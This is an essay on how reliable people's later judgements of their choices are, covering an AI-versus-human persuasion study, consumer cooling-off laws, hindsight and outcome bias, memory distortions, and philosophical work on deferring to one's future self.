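Most studies of persuasion measure whether people change their minds, but both good advice and exploitation can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged typed messages with either an AI system or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI systems moved these ratings more than any group of human persuaders did, including elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

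In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who'd had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made. They averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims may give a listener more chances to hear the argument that suits her best, though each claim might also persuade a little on its own. People were poor at screening out false claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger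 share of falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuasion from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

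These later choices and opinions are not hindsight evaluations of the original donation. Someone who gives nothing the second time may regret the first gift, or may be glad of it and think one gift was enough. An opinion can also fade because someone forgets the arguments, without deciding they were bad. The study therefore measured how persuasive AI systems were and how long the effect lasted, but not whether the systems led people to make choices they later thought were mistakes.

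*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes a 1968 study by the *UCLA Law Review* which reported that doorstep customers were often dissatisfied. Some realised after the salesman left that they neither wanted nor needed what they had bought. Doorstep sales accounted for 670 of about 3,000 complaints to Wisconsin's attorney general, according to figures given to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. These figures don't show what share of all buyers were unhappy, because satisfied customers have no reason to complain.

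Some of those unhappy buyers never overrated the product. One man correctly judged that he didn't want the magazines he was offered, but he told the regulator that he had agreed to buy them because it was the only way to get the salesman out of his house.

### Cooling-off periods

Many laws let buyers reconsider a purchase by giving them a few days to cancel. Sovern traces American cooling-off periods to a 1964 British law on buying goods in instalments. Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and the Federal Trade Commission later gave Americans three days to cancel most purchases made at home. In the European Union, people who buy online or on the doorstep have 14 days from receiving the goods to cancel for any reason, according to the European Commission (2017). If the seller hasn't clearly told them about this right, they have a year.

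A buyer who reconsiders a purchase during a cooling-off period may be evaluating it in hindsight or making another forecast. Someone who has received a coat can try it on, but someone who cancels a gym membership before the first visit is still predicting its value, though without the salesperson present. Cooling-off periods therefore work best against pressure and passing moods, and do little about a fault that appears after six months.

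Few buyers use cooling-off periods to cancel. Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer one, and only five reported losing more than 10% of their customers to cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. This suggests that many people don't read the notice. But sellers decided for themselves whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

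Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. One introduction agency told the researchers that about three clients a month changed their minds, but only one in three of them cancelled after talking to the agency. Sellers also reported that many used-car dealers asked customers to sign away the right when they collected the car, and that customers usually signed because they wanted to drive it home.

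A low cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence that buyers are content. Suppose that 20% of buyers come to regret a purchase. If half of them realise in time, half of those know that they can cancel, and sellers talk two-thirds of those who know out of cancelling, fewer than 2% of buyers will cancel. The right to cancel could also help buyers even if no one used it, by discouraging sales methods that would lead to cancellations, though Sovern doubts that cancellations are common enough to have this effect.

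The right to cancel can even help make the sale. Some of the Victorian sellers mentioned it to reassure hesitant customers. At one telecommunications company whose staff did this, 20% of customers cancelled. After the company told its staff to stop, the rate fell to 5%. This is one company's account, and it doesn't include the number of sales before and after the change. But it suggests that people judge a purchase less carefully when they expect to be able to cancel.

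People may also persuade themselves that a purchase was right after they have made it. Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University compared cooling-off periods with an opt-in rule, under which a sale goes through only if the buyer later confirms it. They tested both in an online survey of 759 people, according to the version of their findings published by the Australian consumer group Consumer Action. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

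## How reliable is hindsight?

Someone who looks back on a choice can ask how good the outcome was, how good the choice was given what they knew at the time, or what they would choose now. People often treat these as one question by asking whether the choice "worked", but the answers can differ. For example, a man tries coffee because a friend persuades him to, and he dislikes it. The outcome was bad, but the choice was reasonable because the friend knew him well and one cup costs little. Knowing that he dislikes coffee, he would now order something else.

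A simple bet shows the difference between a good choice and a good outcome. Suppose a ticket costs 50 and pays 100 if a wheel stops on red. The buyer gains 40 on average if the wheel has a 90% chance of red, but loses 40 on average if the chance is 10%.

| | Red comes up (buyer gains 50) | Red doesn't come up (buyer loses 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of red | Good choice, good outcome: buy again | Good choice, bad outcome: buy again |
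| 10% chance of red | Bad choice, good outcome: don't buy again | Bad choice, bad outcome: don't buy again |

The realised value depends only on the column. The quality of the choice depends only on the row, and so does the right decision next time, because the buyer knows the odds and one spin doesn't change them. If she had to guess the odds, a spin would teach her something about the wheel, so she might be right to buy a ticket today and right to refuse one tomorrow.

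### Remembering a surprise as predictable

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning what happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003) gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating how the war ended, which was different for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the account. The table gives the average estimates from 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem.

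| Ending | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate from the group told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

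Some of this could be sensible learning, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain fighters are harder to beat than she had thought. So in a second experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done if they hadn't known the ending. The shift was still 9.2 points, even though they were estimating their own earlier state of mind, which the ending could not have influenced.

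People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

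The bias matters in court, where jurors must decide whether an accident was foreseeable. *Hindsight bias* (2007), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that hired nobody to watch a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made no difference, as 56% of them still found the city negligent. Fischhoff also concludes that warning people about the bias doesn't help, in his retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

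The bias is well known, but its size is uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

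One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), which repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons found a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure covers the same questions and has a nearly identical summary, so the two may report the same data. Blank and colleagues (2026) studied scientists' expectations about their own research and, in a passage Rubin quotes, conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. It seems safer to say that knowing the outcome often distorts people's memory of what they expected than to assume it always does.

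### Judging a choice by its result

Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. Outcome bias can lead them to rate the same choice as better when it turns out well, even when they know the exact probability of the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician made the decision, their average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

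Medical decisions are complicated, and the students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles. A man can take \$200 or an 80% chance of \$300, and he chooses the gamble, which is worth \$240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although they knew the odds and that a fair roulette wheel determined the result.

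In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after death |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These differences are larger than those in the original study, probably partly because its students rated several versions of each case and some remembered their earlier answers. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell from their results whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

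People may not agree that judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight students, and the seven who said that outcomes shouldn't count still showed the bias. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that outcomes should count. The 44 who said they shouldn't still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after death (0.96). So those 44 failed to follow their own standard, while the majority had a different standard or meant something different by a "good decision".

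### What luck teaches

Both biases make it harder to learn from experience. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 10% chance, so he should expect two to happen, but six do. His forecasts were too low, and he should take small risks more seriously. But if he now remembers giving each of those six events a 40% chance, then none of the events he remembers as unlikely happened, and he sees no reason to change how he forecasts.

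Outcome bias can make someone give up a good policy after bad luck. Suppose a person faces the choice between \$200 and the gamble ten times, and switches permanently to the sure \$200 after her first loss. She will gamble about 4.5 times on average. Each gamble is worth an average of \$40 more than the sure payment, so her expected gain over always taking the \$200 is about \$180, compared with \$400 if she gambled all ten times.

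Good luck can be more harmful than bad luck, because some bad policies nearly always work. A shortcut that saves \$50 each time but has a 1% chance of causing \$10,000 of damage loses about \$50 per use on average. Yet about 82% of people who take it 20 times will never see the damage, and they will recommend the shortcut if they judge it by its results.

After a disaster, hindsight can lead people to propose too narrow a remedy. Yudkowsky discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs about the seals, and acting on them seems in retrospect to require few resources. But nobody knew beforehand which warning would matter, so preventing the disaster would have required acting on every warning that looked equally serious. One commenter replied that some failures are foreseeable and that a critic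 can invoke hindsight bias too readily. To judge whether a particular failure was foreseeable, an investigator would have to examine the other warnings from the time and count how many were not followed by a failure.

### When an outcome is evidence about the reasoning

Outcomes can help in judging some choices, though not that of the man who gambled on a fair wheel. Baron and Hershey identify two ways they can help. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result suggests that the risk may have been visible beforehand. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably start by suspecting that the space agency made a bad decision. An outcome can also improve estimates of the odds in later, similar choices.

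The case is harder when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, the philosopher Aaron Bronfman argues that the outcome can still be evidence about the reasoning. He imagines a basketball fan who has read all the reports about a star player's plans and concludes that the player will probably stay in Cleveland. The player leaves for Miami, and the fan wonders whether the reports supported her conclusion or she misread them.

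Bronfman compares ideal reasoning to an expert. If the fan had learned that a better reasoner studied the same reports and expected the player to stay, the fan should have become more confident that he would. Learning that the reports supported this conclusion should have had the same effect. So the player was more likely to stay if the fan's evidence supported expecting him to. If a hypothesis makes an event more likely and the event doesn't happen, that is evidence against the hypothesis, and Bronfman sees no reason to exempt hypotheses about reasoning.

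Suppose the fan is 80% sure that her reasoning was sound. If it was, the player had a 70% chance of staying, and if it wasn't, he had a 40% chance. After he leaves, the probability that her reasoning was sound is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.6}=0.67.$$

One failed prediction has reduced her confidence that her reasoning was sound from 80% to 67%, so she should still think she probably reasoned well and was unlucky. If she had made ten independent predictions by the same method and only four came true, her confidence would fall to 37%. A single failure can be strong evidence of unsound reasoning when sound reasoning would have made success nearly certain. If sound reasoning would have implied a 99% chance of success and unsound reasoning 60%, one failure would reduce her confidence from 80% to 9%.

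The fan could blame the reports, since good evidence sometimes misleads. Bronfman replies with the example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Ten heads in a row are evidence against its being fair, even though a fair coin can produce them. The standard for good reasoning also stays the same, though it may seem unfair to criticise the fan using a fact she couldn't have known. The outcome only helps her estimate whether she met that standard, and she could have met it and still been wrong.

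Bronfman allows exceptions. If someone is certain what the evidence supports, as with the odds on a fair wheel, there is no doubt for the outcome to resolve. The argument can also fail when belief affects the result. Suppose a crowded liferaft is less likely to reach shore, and every passenger has the same evidence about its safety. If that evidence supports confidence, more people will climb aboard and make the raft less safe.

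This argument supports a modest adjustment that depends on how doubtful the reasoning was in the first place. It doesn't justify rating a gamble as good when it wins and bad when it loses, or forgetting what one expected.

### How memory departs from experience

Hindsight also requires the agent to know how good the outcome was. Once an experience is over, the agent has to rely on remembered utility. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves to report their pain every minute. Afterwards the patients rated the total pain. Their ratings closely followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, though colonoscopies ranged from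 a few minutes to more than an hour.

Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule. In the rule's simplest form, a person remembers an episode as being about as bad as the average of its worst and last moments. The two imaginary procedures below show how this can reverse a comparison.

| | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short procedure | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
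| Long procedure | 2, 5, 8, 4, 1 | 20 | 4.5 |

The long procedure contains all the pain of the short one and two more minutes of discomfort, but the rule implies that patients will remember it as less painful. *Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another in later years.

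The longer ending was assigned at random, so the trial is better evidence of cause than the earlier correlations. But the effect was only half a point, so a gentle ending changes the memory of the procedure only slightly. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek et al., 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of about 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later ratings. The average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, and duration had almost no effect. Duration neglect is therefore better established than any special role for the peak and the end. If realised value is total experience over time, neglecting duration is a serious fault in a hindsight evaluation, because someone comparing a bad week with a bad month may remember them as equally bad.

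### Remembering choices kindly

People's memories can also be biased towards the option they chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. When participants later tried to recall which features belonged to which option, they tended to attribute the good ones to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the option they had rejected.

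In *Memory Attributions for Choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) misled some people about which option they had picked. Their memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even if they had rejected it. So at least part of this distortion arises when people reconstruct the choice afterwards, though paying more attention to an option's good features while choosing it could also contribute.

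Other people can influence the reconstruction. In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory* (1999), Kathryn Braun gave people orange juice, some of which she had spoiled with salt and vinegar. Tasters who then saw an advertisement for the juice remembered it as tasting better than the other tasters did. A persuader can therefore raise a hindsight evaluation as well as a foresight evaluation. If an advertisement raised both by 20 points without improving the juice, the drinker would notice no disappointment.

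A much older group of experiments is weaker evidence than it seems that choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, which psychologists long took as proof that people justify their choices to themselves. Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

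Suppose a woman's true liking for two paintings is 6 and 4, but she first rates both 5. She then chooses the painting she prefers and rates both again. If her second ratings are accurate, they will be 6 and 4, and choosing will seem to have changed her preferences, when it only revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen checked this by having some people give both sets of ratings before choosing. Their ratings still moved apart in favour of the item they later chose, so the choice could not have caused the change.

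The criticism weakens decades of earlier evidence, but it doesn't show that choices never change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the problem and still found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The criticism also doesn't explain Henkel and Mather's result, because their participants favoured options they hadn't chosen.

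### The missing comparison

Even someone with a perfect memory sees only the outcome of the plan they chose. That is enough to measure the gap between that plan's predicted and realised value, but not to tell whether another plan would have been better. If a worker takes a job that seemed worth 85 and it turns out to be worth 70, the gap is 15 whatever her other offer would have been like. But she is 20 worse off for her choice if the other job would have been worth 90, and 30 better off if it would have been worth 40. Her disappointment or delight with the job therefore doesn't show whether she chose the better one.

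Learning what the alternative would have brought doesn't always help, because a single comparison is as exposed to luck as a single result. Baron and Hershey told some participants that a man had taken the sure \$200 and then found out how the gamble would have ended. Participants rated his decision at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. His choice and the odds were the same in both cases, so the participants showed outcome bias based on an outcome that never happened.

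Averaging over many choices removes the luck, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Levitt's coin tosses made it possible to estimate this for a group, by comparing people whom chance steered towards a change with the others. An employer who hires after an interview usually has no such comparison group. Suppose half of 100 applicants are good and the interview judges 70% of applicants correctly. The employer hires 50 people, 35 of whom are good, and concludes that the interview works. But if 70% of the applicants were good and the interview were worthless, hiring any 50 would also yield about 35 good workers. The two cases differ in the rejected applicants, of whom 15 would have been good in the first case and 35 in the second.

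An agent tends to carry out the plans it overrates and reject the ones it underrates. Because it sees the results only of plans it carries out, it tends to discover the first kind of mistake but not the second. For example, an employer who wrongly believes that people without degrees make poor workers will not hire any, and so will never have an employee who proves the belief false.

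## When should an agent defer to its later judgement?

An agent can sometimes predict, before acting, how it will judge a plan afterwards. Someone who expects to regret dropping a course may treat that as a reason to stay. Whether it is a good reason depends on why the later judgement would differ from the present one. The agent may know more by then, but it may also have forgotten something or acquired different tastes.

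### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for beliefs. Let $P_0(A)$ be the probability that an agent gives to a claim $A$ now, and $P_1(A)$ the probability it will give later. The reflection principle is

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r.$$

An agent should think $A$ 70% likely given that it will later think $A$ 70% likely. If it doesn't know what it will later think, it should average the probabilities it might later give $A$, weighting each by how likely it is to end up with that probability. For example, a patient awaiting a test might think there is a 20% chance that the result will make her 90% sure she is ill and an 80% chance that it will make her 5% sure. She should now be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% sure.

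Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a counterpart for desires. If $D_0(X)$ is how desirable $X$ is to the agent now, all things considered, and $D_1(X)$ is how desirable it will be later, then

$$D_0(X)=E_0[D_1(X)],$$

where $E_0$ is the average the agent expects now. The rule allows tastes to change. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. They break the rule only if they want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that same lunch.

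Suppose a student values an evening course at 80. Next week she will see how earlier students fared. She thinks good and bad news are equally likely, and expects to value the course at 90 after good news and 30 after bad news. Her tastes won't change, she will forget nothing, and she will respond correctly to the news, so her later valuation will be right in either case. The course is therefore worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 to her now, not 80.

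She could defend 80 by putting the chance of good news at five in six, but she has said it is one in two. She could also claim that the course would be worth 70 even after bad news, but that would mean she expects to undervalue it by 40 in that case, and we assumed that she doesn't.

A trader can exploit the inconsistency. Suppose each point is worth £1 to the agent. The trader sells her a place on the course for £79, which seems a bargain to her, and offers her an even £30 bet that the news will be bad, which she considers fair. After the news, he buys the place back for what she then thinks it is worth.

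| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the place | −£79 | −£79 |
| Bets on bad news | −£30 | +£30 |
| Sells the place | +£90 | +£30 |
| Total | −£19 | −£19 |

A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees a loss. A student who foresaw the loss could refuse the first trade. Arntzenius agrees, but still finds it worrying that someone could foresee such a reversal in their desires.

His other argument, which doesn't involve money, is about a friend who starts with your beliefs and values, then learns something relevant to your decision. The friend can't tell you what it is, only what to do. He argues that you should follow the friend's advice, and that a future self who shares your values and has more information is in the same position.

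### When the choice itself is evidence

One unusual kind of decision violates Arntzenius's rule even though nothing distorts the later judgement. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or take both A and B. Box B contains \$1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put \$10 in box A if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory evaluates each option using the probabilities that hold if the agent chooses it. Taking box A alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 = \$9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = \$2. But suppose Mary will see inside the boxes before she is paid. Whatever she sees, she will think taking both is worth \$1 more. She can foresee this and still prefer box A alone.

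Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. Since the money is already in place, it recommends taking both boxes from the start, and Mary's evaluation doesn't reverse. Arntzenius concludes that evidential decision theory is unsatisfactory.

The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that a rule for desires follows from the reflection principle for beliefs. The rule concerns an option's value on the supposition that the agent will later give it a particular value. Mary obeys that rule but breaks the averaged version, because her present value for box A alone uses the 90% chance that the \$10 is there if she takes A alone, whereas her average later value uses her overall chance that it is there. The two theories agree about most plans, such as taking an evening course, because the choice isn't evidence about anything already settled.

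### Forgetting, drugs and persuasion

The reflection principle for beliefs also has counterexamples, and *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects several. In one, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know that you will later forget this, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. The principle implies that you should now be only 10% sure that you are eating spaghetti. In another, you know that you will take a drug called LSQ, which will make you 99% sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. The principle implies that you should already be 99% sure that you can.

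Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens' song. Briggs repairs the principle by applying it only when the agent is certain both that it will learn only truths and that it will revise its beliefs correctly in response. The spaghetti eater and the drug taker can't be certain of both, so the principle no longer applies to them.

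Nobody is completely certain of their future rationality, so Briggs also gives a formula for the other cases:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r-D_r.$$

Here $D_r$ is how much the agent expects $r$ to exceed the probability that its later evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he will convince you completely whatever he says. If he tells you "heads", there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guessed correctly. You will be 100% sure of heads, but you should now discount that by 5 points, to 95%.

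The same correction works for plans. If a customer knows that she will rate a holiday at 80 after a sales presentation, and expects 15 of those points to come from the salesman's charm, she should rate the holiday at 65 now. She can still take her later judgement into account, because part of it will reflect what she learns about the holiday.

An agent that expects to take LSQ is as vulnerable to a Dutch book as the student was. Briggs argues that this agent is self-doubting rather than incoherent, because it expects to have irrational beliefs later but has none now. *Diachronic Dutch Books* criticises the test Briggs uses to distinguish self-doubt from incoherence. If Briggs is right, the student's guaranteed loss shows incoherence only because we assumed that nothing would distort her later judgement.

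The repaired principle can still be uncomfortable. Briggs describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects sound contrary evidence, she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for it to arrive. The same goes for a founder who expects to have good reasons to doubt her business plan by spring.

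### "I'll be glad I did it"

When a plan changes the agent's tastes or attachments, the later self no longer resembles a better-informed friend with the same values. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a common way of deciding in such cases. She was once choosing between working on her paper and going to a film, and concluded that she should work because, if she did, she would be glad the next day. She sets out the reasoning in four steps, roughly as follows.

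1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable and won't depend on misleading evidence.
2. If I will reasonably prefer something later, and I won't then be worse placed to judge facts or values, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

"Glad" here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, and doesn't require feeling happy. Step 1 already excludes some bad arguments, such as the argument that you should take a drug because it would make you content with decisions that harm you.

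Harman thinks step 2 is false. Her clearest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. That preference will be reasonable and involve no mistake. But she has no child to love now, and her life will go much better if she waits. She can correctly predict the later preference and still have no good reason to share it.

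In her other main case, parents can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they decline it, deafness will shape the child's character and friendships. They will love the adult he becomes and won't wish he had turned out very differently. Harman believes they should nevertheless prefer the implant, because on balance deafness limits a person's life. She acknowledges that this is controversial, but she needs only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer leaving the baby deaf. She also applies her analysis to a pregnant woman who reasons that she shouldn't have an abortion because she would come to love the child.

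A critic could keep step 2 and reject step 1 by arguing that love has warped the parents' judgement. Harman replies that a mother can fully accept that it would have been better to wait and still not wish that her child had never been born. Such a mother hasn't overlooked anything, so her judgement contains no error to correct.

Another critic could point out that the girl will be glad either way, because if she waits, she will later have a different child and be glad of that one. By the same reasoning, she should both have a baby now and not have one. This contradiction proves that the reasoning is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. It would disappear if she concluded only that both choices are reasonable, but Harman thinks her reasoning would still be bad, because having a baby at fourteen is not a reasonable choice for her.

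The girl also can't decide by asking which choice would make her more glad. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four can barely support her family, and a fifth child would leave them considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. Hypothetical numbers show why this comparison is misleading.

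| Choice | Her later rating of her life | Her later rating of the alternative | Strength of gladness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fifth child | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Doesn't have one | 80 | 70 | 10 |

She is much gladder about the outcome if she has the child than if she doesn't, but she rates her life higher if she doesn't. Gladness measures how much better the actual outcome seems than the alternative, and loving the child lowers her rating of life without the child.

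Someone might accept these cases and restrict step 2 to preferences that don't arise from love. Harman mentions an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that tests this restriction. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she prefers the less painful operation. On Sunday morning she wakes up unable to remember whether she has had an operation, and hopes she had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. She could have predicted this hope on Thursday, but it was no reason to choose the more painful operation. If the hope is irrational, as some philosophers think, the example doesn't count against step 2. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable.

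She accepts some reasoning of this kind. Working on the paper was the better choice, which is why she should do it and why she would be glad she had. Her predicted gladness was therefore evidence, though not proof, that she should work. She lists several things that cancel this evidence, including love for someone and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. An agent who doesn't know about them may be reasoning well but be unlucky.

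Predicted gladness is evidence that an option is better only if you would be more likely to be glad of it if it were better than if it were worse. Suppose you think two options are equally likely to be the better one, and you would be glad of the first with a probability of 90% if it were better and 30% if it were worse. Learning that you would be glad of it raises the probability that it is better from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If you would become so attached to the result that you'd be glad with a probability of 95% in either case, the probability stays at 50%.

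### Experiences that no one can imagine beforehand

Harman assumes that the girl and the parents can tell which option would be better. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices we can't estimate what one of the options is worth. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have had it, and personally transformative if it changes your values. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires tell you they would never go back, but you can't imagine what they enjoy, and they judge their new lives by a vampire's tastes.

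Paul's best-known real example is having a child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from the natural way of deciding, which is to imagine what being a parent would be like for you. To choose rationally in this way, you need to give that outcome a value, but you can't do so because you can't know what having your own child is like until you have one. Paul concludes that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing to remain childless is rational on this basis. Her conclusion applies to this way of choosing, not to every possible reason for having children.

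Her critics mostly accept that the experience is new but think we can still evaluate it. According to *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a new experience resembles familiar ones in some respects, so we often know enough to assign probabilities to how much we would like it. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision.

Suppose someone rates a childless life at 55. She can't imagine parenthood, but thinks it has a 20% chance of being worth 20 to her, a 50% chance of being worth 60 and a 30% chance of being worth 90. Its expected value is then 4 + 30 + 27 = 61, so she should have a child. If the chances were 40%, 40% and 20%, the expected value would be 50 and she should not. She can do this calculation without imagining the experience, but her answer depends on where she gets the probabilities.

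Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine parenthood can still rely on what parents say about its value. She also considers an objection that follows from her earlier paper. Parents may conclude that having their children was the better choice because they are glad the children exist, but they would be glad even if it were not the better choice. So a parent who describes her daily life is a better source on the value of parenthood than one who says she wouldn't change anything.

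These replies work better against the claim that we can't know what an experience is like than against the problem of changing values. Even if the woman knew exactly how much she would enjoy being a parent, she would still have to decide how much that later enjoyment should count against what she cares about now.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew suggests treating a person making a choice that may change their values, such as whether to adopt a child, as a group of selves with different values. He proposes that the agent use its present probabilities of the possible outcomes but replace its present values with a weighted average of the values of its past, present and future selves.

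Emigration is another of his examples. The table gives hypothetical ratings for someone choosing whether to emigrate. The future self's ratings come from the person they would become after each choice.

| Self | Emigrating | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 30 | 70 |
| Present | 40 | 60 |
| Future | 90 | 65 |

With equal weights, emigrating is worth 53 and staying 65, so he should stay. If the past self counts for 10%, the present self for 30% and the future self for 60%, emigrating is worth 3 + 12 + 54 = 69 and staying 7 + 18 + 39 = 64, so he should emigrate. If the past self's weight stays at 10%, he should emigrate whenever the future self's weight is above about 49%.

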